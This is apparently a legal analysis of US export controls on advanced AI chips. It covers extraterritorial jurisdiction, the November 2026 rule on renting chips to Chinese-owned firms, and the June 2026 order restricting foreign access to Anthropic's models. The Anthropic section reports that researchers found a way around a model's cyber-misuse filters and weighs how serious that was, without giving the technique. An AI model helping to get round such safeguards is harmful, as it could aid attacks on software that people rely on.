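The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the main threshold at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. The accelerator's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 can come under the same control if its performance per square millimeter is high enough, since a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips to the same effect.

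Suppose a Japanese cloud company has bought a thousand of these accelerators from Taiwan and wants to resell them. The chips have never been in the United States, and neither the seller nor most of its possible buyers are American. BIS can still regulate the resale because the chips' TPP of 16,000 meets the product test, the factory used American equipment, and the rule covers destinations worldwide. Whether the Japanese company needs a license depends on who buys the chips and where they go.

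| Buyer | License needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A German company training its own models in Germany | No | Neither the destination nor the buyer requires one |
| The German subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes | Its parent has its headquarters in China |
| A Malaysian company with a data center in Malaysia | Yes | Malaysia is one of five countries added in November 2026 |
| The Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company | No, if the seller reports the sale | American-owned buyers are exempt in those five countries |
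| A company in Shanghai | Yes | China is a restricted destination |

The other four countries added in November 2026 are Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) attributes their addition to the risk that chips sold there will end up elsewhere. The same rule can require a license for the German buyer if it plans to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

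The Japanese company also has to check again if its plans change, because the rules cover resale inside Japan as well as shipment abroad. If it sells to the Malaysian company without a license, it violates American law even if Japan and Malaysia both allow the sale.

A Taiwanese factory may not know how powerful a customer's chip design will be, so BIS makes factories presume that certain advanced chips are controlled accelerators unless there is specific evidence that they are not. Since November 2026, designers in restricted countries, or with parent companies there, have had fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

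### Four premises of the case for legality

Whether the United States may require a license for the Japanese company's sale is disputed. The case that it may do so rests on four premises:

1. A state may regulate what foreigners do abroad if it has a genuine connection to their conduct.
2. The use of American technology, or a threat to American security, supplies that connection.
3. The sales covered by the rule contribute to such a threat.
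4. The government is acting on the threat and is not using it as a pretext for economic aims.

Dodge, Voetelink and Teter all accept that a genuine connection is necessary. American officials could try to avoid this requirement by calling the rule a condition of access, under which anyone who uses American technology must accept limits on what they make with it. That description fits the 1959 version fairly well, because of the written assurances, but it fits poorly where a factory bought its equipment before BIS wrote the restriction, perhaps from a Dutch supplier. The United States may refuse to supply that factory in future, but a fine for selling the factory's products is a command rather than a condition of access.

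Dodge, on the Transnational Litigation Blog, doubts that the origin of technology is a sufficient connection for jurisdiction. He finds that none of the six traditional grounds supports the rule, and he is not convinced that states have recognized the origin of technology as a new one.

Voetelink relies instead on the protective principle, arguing that the United States may act when a foreign company uses sensitive American technology to make something that an adversary could use against the United States. His conclusion depends on reading the principle broadly, as covering conduct that poses a threat, so that the likely use of the chips matters more than the seller's motive. The Restatement's wording, which Teter quotes, is narrower and covers foreigners' conduct "directed against the security" of the state, such as espionage or counterfeiting its currency. A Japanese company that resells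 chips for profit is not directing anything against the United States.

The threat must also be real. In Huawei's case, Voetelink cites American fears that the Chinese government could spy through hidden access points in the company's network equipment. This resembles traditional espionage, but it explains a ban on Huawei's network equipment better than a ban on selling disk drives to Huawei. The United States defends the chip controls by arguing that China wants to lead the world in AI and would use that lead to design weapons, plan military operations and build autonomous military systems. China's policy of "Military-Civil Fusion", which aims to bring civilian technology into the armed forces, makes it harder to treat a commercial buyer as harmless.

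Voetelink considers this enough to justify the rules in principle. But he also calls it a big step from espionage to the development of AI, and he criticizes American officials for giving general reasons that do not always show how a particular extension protects the country. The same criticism applies to the November 2026 rule. BIS lists dangers such as better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation, but listing them does not establish that selling a thousand chips to a Malaysian company contributes to any of them. To make that connection, BIS relies on the risk of diversion, so it needs evidence about Malaysia as well as China.

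Teter argues that if BIS identifies a product as dangerous, international law should largely defer to that judgment, even if the control covers many buyers. Teter would therefore accept the advanced-computing rule but rejects the versions that cover any product sold to a listed company. These now apply to hundreds of companies, including more than 150 linked to Huawei and nearly 100 that BIS associates with China's AI industry. In theory, a French manufacturer could break American law by selling one of them a robot vacuum cleaner, if the factory that made the vacuum's chips used American technology. Companies sell such products freely everywhere else. Teter infers that BIS does not consider them dangerous, because it could have put them on the control list if it did.

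This inference does not always hold, because the danger may come from the buyer rather than the product. Almost any useful product helps a missile factory, and Teter accepts that a complete ban on supplying one would probably be lawful. The same reasoning could apply to Huawei if weakening the whole company makes American networks safer. It is harder to apply as the list grows to include commercial companies with no clear military role, and BIS would need to explain why each is dangerous enough to justify a ban on ordinary goods.

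Teter also doubts that the government always acts in good faith, because in a trade deal with China it suspended an extension of the rules to companies half-owned by listed ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) has since prolonged that suspension to January 10, 2027. Trading a measure for an economic concession makes it harder to call the measure essential, though governments can also bargain over real security measures, as they do in arms control.

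Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has given American companies a route to licenses for exporting certain advanced chips to China, with volumes capped at 50 percent of US shipments. This may be a sensible way to limit China's total computing power while keeping some influence over its market, but it makes it hard to argue that every foreign sale of a comparable chip threatens vital American interests. A further objection to the chip controls is that the exemption for American-owned data centers in Malaysia also gives American cloud companies an advantage over their Malaysian competitors.

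On balance, the legal case for the rule is strongest when an advanced AI chip is sold to a buyer in China or under Chinese control. It is weaker for a sale to an independent Malaysian company, and weaker still for a disk drive.

### What the silence of allies shows

How governments respond when their companies must obey the rule could settle some of these doubts. The governments of Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands did not protest, unlike the European governments in 1982, and by October 2023 Dodge found that they supported the chip controls. China did protest, and has since written the same kind of controls itself.

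In 2018 the UN's International Law Commission concluded that states' failure to react to a practice can be evidence that they accept it as law, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. The circumstances called for a reaction here because the rule restricted what Dutch and Korean companies could sell. It is less clear whether the governments were free to react, since Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defense. Most states also do not recognize Taiwan as a state, so it is uncertain how much its silence counts.

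The governments also had a practical reason to stay quiet, whatever they thought of the law, because the United States had given them or their companies exemptions. BIS gave one-year licenses to TSMC of Taiwan and to Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea so that their factories in China could keep operating. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States exempted allies from its new rules on foreign goods sold to Russia if they adopted similar controls of their own. Voetelink thinks this was probably meant to prevent the kind of criticism the United States had faced in 1982.

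The silence matters most for Dodge's position, because if enough states accept that the origin of technology justifies control, origin becomes a genuine connection and his doubt no longer applies. The Dutch and Japanese governments, however, responded to the United States by agreeing to adopt their own export controls. This suggests that they share some of its security concerns. It does not show that they accept its power over Dutch and Japanese goods, since a government that wants to decide for itself what its companies may export also has good reason to pass its own controls.

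This evidence is more useful to Voetelink, who relies on an existing ground of jurisdiction, the protective principle. That principle is more convincing when other governments have examined a threat and taken it seriously. Still, he warns that the absence of criticism "can easily be mistaken for acquiescence", and it gives American officials little reason to explain their measures better.

Governments were also largely silent about the Huawei rule, even though it covered ordinary goods. Their silence is some evidence against Teter's view that such controls are unlawful. Teter explains it by arguing that Huawei and the other early targets looked like genuine threats. If so, the silence is evidence only about controls on those companies, not on the hundreds that BIS listed later.

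In 2025, allies complained about the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for their own purchases. According to Morrison Foerster, they objected to its impact, which is different from claiming that the rule was illegal. Still, the objection suggests that their earlier silence had a lot to do with whom the controls burdened. It is too early to know how governments will respond to the worldwide scope that BIS kept in November 2026, or to the new license requirement for Malaysia and the other four countries.

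Several important allies appear to tolerate American control over advanced chips going to China. Their tolerance makes the control easier to defend, but it does not amount to general acceptance that American law applies to American technology wherever it goes.

### Why a legal challenge is unlikely to succeed

A government that objected to these controls would have trouble finding a court to hear its case. The International Court of Justice has heard claims about violations of sovereignty, but the United States withdrew its general consent to the court's jurisdiction in 1985, after Nicaragua sued it. The United States would therefore have to agree to a new case.

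In December 2022, China filed a complaint against the US chip controls at the World Trade Organization, which can hear a dispute without American consent. WTO rules prohibit most trade restrictions, but Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a state take action that it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The United States has long maintained that no panel may review such a decision.

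A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in a dispute over Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit. It held that states may generally define their own security interests but must do so in good faith, and may not avoid their obligations by relabeling a trade interest as a security interest. The panel accepted Russia's defense because of the state of relations between the two countries. Under this test, the United States would have a reasonable defense of its controls on AI chips, which have plausible military uses, but would have more difficulty defending controls on vacuum cleaners and old laptops.

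A WTO ruling against the United States would probably have no effect. The losing party can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, and the ruling does not take effect until the appeal ends. The Appellate Body has no members because the United States has blocked new appointments for years, so the United States could leave the case unresolved indefinitely by appealing.

Foreign companies cannot bring a WTO case, and Congress has barred private parties from using WTO law to challenge federal agencies in American courts, so they would have to argue from American law. Their best argument begins with the export statute, which gives the president power over items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". American courts read an ambiguous statute so that it does not violate international law, a rule named after the 1804 *Charming Betsy* case. Teter argues that if international law gives the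 United States no jurisdiction over a Seagate drive in Singapore, the statute does not authorize BIS to control the drive's sale to Huawei.

The argument is serious, but it would be hard to win in court because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review. A company would usually have to show that BIS plainly exceeded its powers and violated a clear and mandatory prohibition. In a 2022 case brought by FedEx, the federal appeals court in Washington compared such claims to a "Hail Mary" pass, a desperate last throw in American football. The same year, in a case about a Chinese textile company, the court read the statute broadly enough to let BIS put companies on the Entity List over human rights abuses. Another court could distinguish that ruling because it came at a preliminary stage and did not concern foreign-made goods. But a company asking judges to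 narrow the statute on a question of national security can take little encouragement from it.

A company could also argue that Congress gave BIS too much power without a guiding principle, but courts rarely strike down a statute for that reason. An American company that lost heavily because of the rule might seek compensation for a taking of its property, but the rule would remain in force even if the company won.

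A company that BIS has already penalized has a better chance of getting a court to hear its challenge, because the statute allows courts to review civil penalties. The company could argue that BIS had no jurisdiction over the sale. But it would first have to break the rule and risk losing access to American goods and technology. Few chipmakers could take that risk, since they need American software and equipment to stay in production.

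## The November 2026 US rule on renting AI chips to Chinese companies

American licensing rules for AI chips long applied only when a chip crossed a border or changed hands. A company in Shanghai that could not buy Nvidia's accelerators could therefore rent them from a data center in Malaysia. On November 19, 2026, BIS extended the rules to larger rentals by adding section 744.24 to the EAR. Under that section, a Malaysian company may need an American license before it rents chips to a customer in Singapore.

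### How rentals stayed outside the controls

In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that until November 2026 a data center could serve customers in countries to which exporting the chips required a license.

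Chinese companies made use of this in Southeast Asia, especially in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a Johor data center for Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited such rentals indirectly, by restricting how many advanced chips most countries could import and therefore rent out. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced chips with few limits, and countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost none. For most other countries, the rule capped the total computing power they could import through 2027 at 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, though trusted operators could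 obtain more. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

The cap would have applied to Malaysian banks and hospitals as well as to data centers with Chinese customers. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and, according to Morrison Foerster, removed most of it in November 2026, including its control on model weights.

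The replacement rule applies according to who rents the chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, so that the rules for remote access would match those for physical shipment. The government put the rule into force without first asking for public comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies can still comment until January 19, 2027.

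### What section 744.24 requires

A supplier needs a license to send an advanced AI chip to a foreign data center if the supplier knows that the data center will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The rule also covers indirect access, such as renting through a reseller. BIS decides on applications case by case.

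Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer that awareness when a supplier deliberately avoids finding out. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects chip exporters, foundries and data centers to investigate who owns their customers.

The license requirement still applies after the chips are sold. BIS can treat a rental much like a shipment because American law defines an "in-country transfer" to include a change in an item's use or user, even if the item does not move. If a Malaysian operator buys chips to serve local banks and later starts renting them to a Chinese company, it needs a license for the new customer. Morrison Foerster points out that this holds even for someone who took no part in the original export.

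There is no de minimis level for American chips, so an operator cannot claim an exemption because such a chip makes up only a small share of a foreign-built server's value.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it considers them less dangerous. The exemption leaves much ordinary business unrestricted, but a customer can use the same chips to rank videos one week and train a language model the next. An operator that relies on the exemption therefore has to know something about what its customer is running.

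Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". That wording puts their supply of chips at risk but does not include a fine.

The separate license requirement for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries applies regardless of who the data center's customers are, and the commerce secretary can add more countries. A Malaysian-owned operator may therefore need permission both to buy its chips and to rent them to a Chinese company. American-owned operators are exempt from the country requirement but not from section 744.24.

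### How many chips reach the threshold

BIS defines a significant volume as more than 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP) in aggregate. Converting this to a number of chips requires each chip's speed, which Nvidia publishes in its specifications. Nvidia often advertises speeds "with sparsity", a technique that skips some of the zeros in a calculation, but TPP uses the lower speed without it. Using the advertised 8-bit speed for the H100 would double its TPP and put the threshold at 379 chips instead of 758.

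| Nvidia chip | Trillions of operations per second, without sparsity | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 758 |
| Blackwell B200 | 4,500 at 8 bits | 36,000 | 334 |
| Blackwell in a GB200 system | 5,000 at 8 bits | 40,000 | 301 |
| Blackwell Ultra in a GB300 system | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 | 201 |

Nvidia sells GB300 systems in racks of 72 chips, so three racks are enough to exceed the threshold. Large data centers hold tens of thousands of chips, and an operator could exceed it with one medium-sized customer.

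The rule adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. Operators therefore cannot avoid the threshold simply by splitting a customer's chips between linked sites. A customer with 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 in a linked facility near Kuala Lumpur has access to about 12.7 million TPP. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese-owned customers from the rest.

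TPP measures how fast chips work, not how long a customer rents them. In 2024 the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported training its V3 model with about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same TPP. A company renting 757 H100s, just under the threshold, could do that much computing in about five months. V3 is well behind the best models of late 2026, which take far more computing power to train. The threshold therefore makes it hard to train a leading model on rented chips, but still allows companies to train smaller models and do a good deal of research.

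### A Malaysian operator with a Singaporean customer

Suppose a Malaysian company bought 1,000 H100s from a Taiwanese supplier in 2025. In 2027 it wants to rent them all to a company incorporated in Singapore whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Hangzhou. The rental comes to about 15.8 million TPP, so the Malaysian company needs a US license, even though neither company is American and nothing in the transaction takes place in the United States.

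BIS bases its jurisdiction on the chips, which are subject to the EAR because their maker used American technology. The location of the customer's parent company determines only which rentals need a license. A state that has jurisdiction over a transaction may single out customers it distrusts, as it does in any embargo. But the parent's headquarters connects the customer to China, so it cannot make up for a weak connection between the operator and the United States.

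Most of the six grounds for jurisdiction clearly do not cover the Malaysian operator. The data center is outside American territory. The operator is Malaysian, and the customer is Singaporean because it is incorporated in Singapore. Passive personality requires an American victim, and there is none. Renting out computers is also not an offence that every state may punish.

The effects principle is more plausible. If the customer trained a model for cyberattacks on American networks, the harm in the United States could be substantial, and more direct than the harm from Soviet gas revenue that the Hague court found too remote in *Sensor*. But BIS does not have to show that the customer plans any such use. For most rentals, the effect depends on what the customer builds, who else obtains it and what they do with it.

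That leaves the protective principle, where BIS has a better argument than it had for disk drives sold to Huawei, because computing power is one of the main things a lab needs to train a dangerous model. Under Voetelink's broad reading, which covers conduct that poses a threat, renting large amounts of computing power to a company that might pass the results to the Chinese armed forces could qualify. Under the Restatement's narrower wording, neither that rental nor the Japanese company's resale of accelerators would qualify.

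Even on the broad reading, the location of a parent's headquarters is a rough guide to danger. The test covers a Singaporean laboratory that models proteins for its Chinese parent, but not a company that has moved its headquarters out of China and has no Chinese parent, even if the same engineers still train the same models. The recommender exemption and case-by-case licensing make the rule more proportionate, but how much they help depends on how BIS uses them.

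Much also depends on how BIS responds if the operator goes ahead without a license. Cutting off the operator's supply of chips would only withhold access, but fining it for renting out chips it already owned would be a command, which only a broad version of the protective principle would support. The American position would be stronger if the operator had bought its chips in 2027 and accepted a license that forbade such rentals.

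### The claim that earlier rentals were already unlawful

The rule also states that some earlier data-center projects for Chinese companies already broke American law. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls its statements about these projects significant but "contestable".

BIS has an argument for some of them, based on the November 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers. If an operator bought chips at a Chinese company's request and gave that company exclusive control of them, the Chinese company might count as the real recipient. In May 2025 BIS also warned that suppliers might need a license if they knew that a data center would train models for Chinese companies and that those models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

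Ordinary rentals seem to have been allowed before the new rule. Operators were told in the opinions of 2009 and 2014 that cloud computing was outside the rules, and as recently as May 2026 BIS let data centers acting in good faith keep using their chips. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, welcomes the new rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) for closing "loopholes", a word that usually means something the law allowed.

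American courts generally do not let an agency punish a company under an interpretation the company had no fair warning of. An operator that rented chips by the hour to a Chinese customer in 2024 would therefore have a strong defense. The defense would be weaker for an operator that served as a front for a buyer it knew could not get a license.

The claim matters even if BIS never brings a case over it. A bank considering a loan to a Malaysian operator has to consider that some of the operator's past income may have come from violations.

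### Reaching the operator through its nationality

The United States could avoid much of the difficulty over chips by regulating American cloud companies. Under the nationality principle, such rules could cover chips already abroad, and BIS would not need to show where the chips came from.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how far this would reach. They collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-center projects, worth about $360 billion, in 123 countries outside the United States, and recorded who operated each one. An operator could be the company that ran the facility or one that provided cloud services from it.

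| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% |
| Neither, or not identified | 74% | 47% |

American companies operated 27 percent of the projects that reportedly had AI uses, and these accounted for 56 percent of the value. If investment is a fair guide to computing capacity, a rule that covered only American operators would reach roughly half of foreign capacity.

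These figures are rough. The data ends in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53 percent of the projects, worth 36 percent of the total, so the true American share may be higher. They also classified companies by headquarters, but a local subsidiary of Amazon or Microsoft may legally be a foreign company, in which case the United States would have to direct its order to the parent.

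A rule based on American nationality would also miss the projects that worry BIS most, those run by Malaysian or Singaporean operators with Chinese customers. If Chinese companies moved their business to such operators, American cloud companies would lose those customers and the computing would continue elsewhere. This is a good practical reason for BIS to control the chip, although it does not strengthen the legal basis for doing so.

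### What the CLOUD Act does about conflicting laws

The United States has already faced a similar problem with data. In December 2013 a federal judge in New York issued a warrant for emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft, an American company, stored the emails in Dublin and refused to hand them over. In 2016 an appeals court sided with Microsoft. It relied on the presumption that the Supreme Court had used in *Morrison* and held that the Stored Communications Act did not apply abroad. The government argued that the warrant was not extraterritorial because Microsoft could retrieve the emails from its US offices.

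Congress settled the question by passing the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court. The act requires a provider subject to American jurisdiction to produce data that it possesses or controls, whether the data is inside or outside the country. The Court then dismissed the case as moot.

The Act also gives a provider facing conflicting laws 14 days after receiving an order to ask a judge to cancel or change it. The customer must not be an American or live in the United States, and compliance must create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government, meaning one that has made an agreement with the United States under the Act and gives providers similar rights. The judge may grant the request if disclosure would in fact break that law and the interests of justice favor canceling or changing the order. The judge considers both governments'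 interests, the penalties the provider could face, the customer's and the provider's ties to the United States, how important the data is, and whether investigators could get it in a less harmful way.

The Supreme Court refused to do this kind of balancing in *Empagran*, but here Congress told judges to do it and listed the factors. However, the procedure covers few countries. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. When American law conflicts with the law of a country without an agreement, a provider has to rely on ordinary comity, which the Act left in place.

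Section 744.24 has no procedure like the CLOUD Act's. A Malaysian operator can apply for a license and explain that another government has ordered it to honor a contract, but BIS has no list of foreign interests it must weigh, and no judge makes the decision. So far the gap is mostly theoretical, because Malaysian law allows the operator to turn the Chinese customer away. If China or Malaysia penalized the operator for doing so, such a procedure would be useful, and Washington could also use it to reward governments that reach agreements with the US on chip controls.

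The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let BIS require licenses for remote access, so BIS would no longer have to treat a rental as a transfer of the chip. The bill could also cover a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia, which section 744.24 does not seem to reach because it applies to exports, reexports and transfers in foreign countries. US jurisdiction is clearest in that case because the data center is on American soil. For the operator in Malaysia, the bill would strengthen BIS's authority under American law but would not create a new connection under international law.

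### How host governments and companies have responded

The governments whose companies must obey the rule have mostly cooperated. On November 18 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centers to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also said Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants reexporting chips illegally and would ask Washington how the rule applied to services for third parties.

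Singapore went further when its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to facilitate American checks on how companies there use advanced chips (Tham, 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Such consent removes the usual legal objection to inspections on foreign soil. Wong also expected the economic impact to be manageable because most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go on to other countries (CNA, 2026, *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*). His government still wanted "trusted access" to chips for legitimate businesses, in the words of the digital minister, Josephine Teo (Ng, 2026, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions*).

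The first enforcement steps depended on this cooperation. On November 24 BIS added the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and six related entities, including Speedmatrix, to the Entity List over the risk that they would divert chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) describes how Malaysia then had its investment agency tell data centers not to host or serve the seven entities. BIS could not have closed a server room in Johor, but Malaysia's instruction may have much the same effect. Singapore is also investigating Megaspeed for possible breaches of Singaporean law, according to *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026).

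A government with a lot to lose might cooperate with the rule even if it thought the rule was illegal, so cooperation does not show agreement that the United States has jurisdiction. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower status in the American export-control system. Malaysia has a lot to lose. Mustaffa reports that data centers and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, and that the United States was its largest foreign investor.

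On December 1, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepted American conditions on American companies that make chips in Malaysia but refused similar conditions on companies from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Anwar was talking about investment and chip production, so his statement does not directly reject section 744.24. Still, he distinguished between companies by nationality, and a rule that stops a Malaysian operator from serving a Chinese customer is hard to reconcile with that distinction.

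China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

Investors reacted within a day of the announcement. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reports that shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian data-center contractor, fell as much as 19 percent on November 17. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left the market, and that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. A former manager of a Malaysian project, speaking anonymously from Shanghai, guessed that up to half of the capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built. Others in the industry expected less damage to data centers that mainly serve social media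 and online shops, some of whose work falls under the recommender exemption.

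## The June 2026 US order on foreign users of Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the US government cut off foreign users of two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by sending a letter to Anthropic, the San Francisco company that offered them. Anthropic provided the models over the internet, so its customers never held a copy of either one. The November rule on chip rentals, by contrast, has to reach machines in other countries.

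### From the letter of June 12 to the withdrawal

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong filters against requests that could help a hacker. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations that look for and repair weaknesses in software.

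At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to obtain a license before any export, reexport or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and the company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that later represented a customer against the government.

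Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, because it could not check its users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

Two weeks later, Lutnick partly relented. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a June 26 letter in which he dropped the license requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign staff, and to Anthropic's foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

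On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the whole order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter and promised the government early access to future models, prompt reports of serious ways around its safeguards, and computing power for joint research. Fable 5 returned on July 1. The controls had lasted 18 days, but ending them did not restore foreign organizations to their earlier position. Anthropic no longer needed a license, but it was still coordinating with the government on which further American and foreign partners could use Mythos 5.

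### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order came after researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, reported finding a way around Fable 5's filters.

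*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts of how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the technique made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed a few minor software flaws that other companies' public models could also find. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, but Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could do the same.

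Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, for the technical work. Anthropic says researchers from that center agreed that both its old and its new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, the case for a worldwide emergency order looks weak. But Anthropic itself says the model underneath the filters is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, so officials had reason to take a possible gap in the filters seriously.

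### What an "is informed" letter does

An "is informed" letter is a private notice from BIS telling a company that it now needs a license for a particular export. It takes effect immediately, without a published draft or public comment. BIS has regularly sent such letters to American companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but Kessler said BIS does not need their approval for these letters (S&P Global, 2026).

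Lutnick cited two legal powers. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, a power the department had never used.

Neither power easily fits a ban on every foreigner, since such a ban treats a Canadian hospital the same as a Chinese intelligence service. The government could answer that a Chinese officer can open an account under a Canadian name, a real difficulty with any online service. Still, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these grounds against all foreign persons regardless of country or purpose.

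In the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked about the second power. They read the statute as requiring the department to consult other agencies and give public notice before classifying something as an emerging technology, and they asked whether it had done so. Kessler's answer describes the usual practice for "is informed" letters but does not settle whether this statute requires more.

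### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The EAR treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a deemed export. If a chip designer in Texas shows controlled plans to an engineer visiting from India, the law treats the plans as exported to India. Foreigners with permanent residence in the United States are exempt.

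The dispute over Anthropic's models is about whether a user receives anything of this kind. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's source code or weights. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control.

| What the government controls | Which foreigners this covers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Employees who can reach them | Ordinary users never receive them |
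| Dangerous answers | Users who obtain, for example, help with a cyberattack | Most answers are harmless |
| Any use of the model | Every user | BIS has long treated remote use of software as outside the rules |

The weights are the clearest case, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. An order limited to weights would have affected some of Anthropic's researchers but not its customers. Dangerous answers are also a plausible target, since the EAR's definition of technology includes information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. But Lutnick named the models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

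The order's effect on ordinary customers depended on the remaining claim, that any use of the model is an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, calls this "a considerable stretch". BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology, and that potential access to it is not enough. This is consistent with BIS's older opinions on cloud computing, which did not count remote use as an export. The pending Remote Access Security Act is further evidence against the claim, because it would give BIS a power that the June order treated as already existing.

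The government's best reply is the risk of distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities this way. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code that people can hardly read. A skilled engineer can sometimes work back from object code to source code, yet the deemed export rule does not cover object code. Distillation may well copy more of what makes a product valuable than that kind of reverse engineering does. Even then, it would more easily justify controls on customers who send suspiciously large numbers of questions than on a Canadian with a single account.

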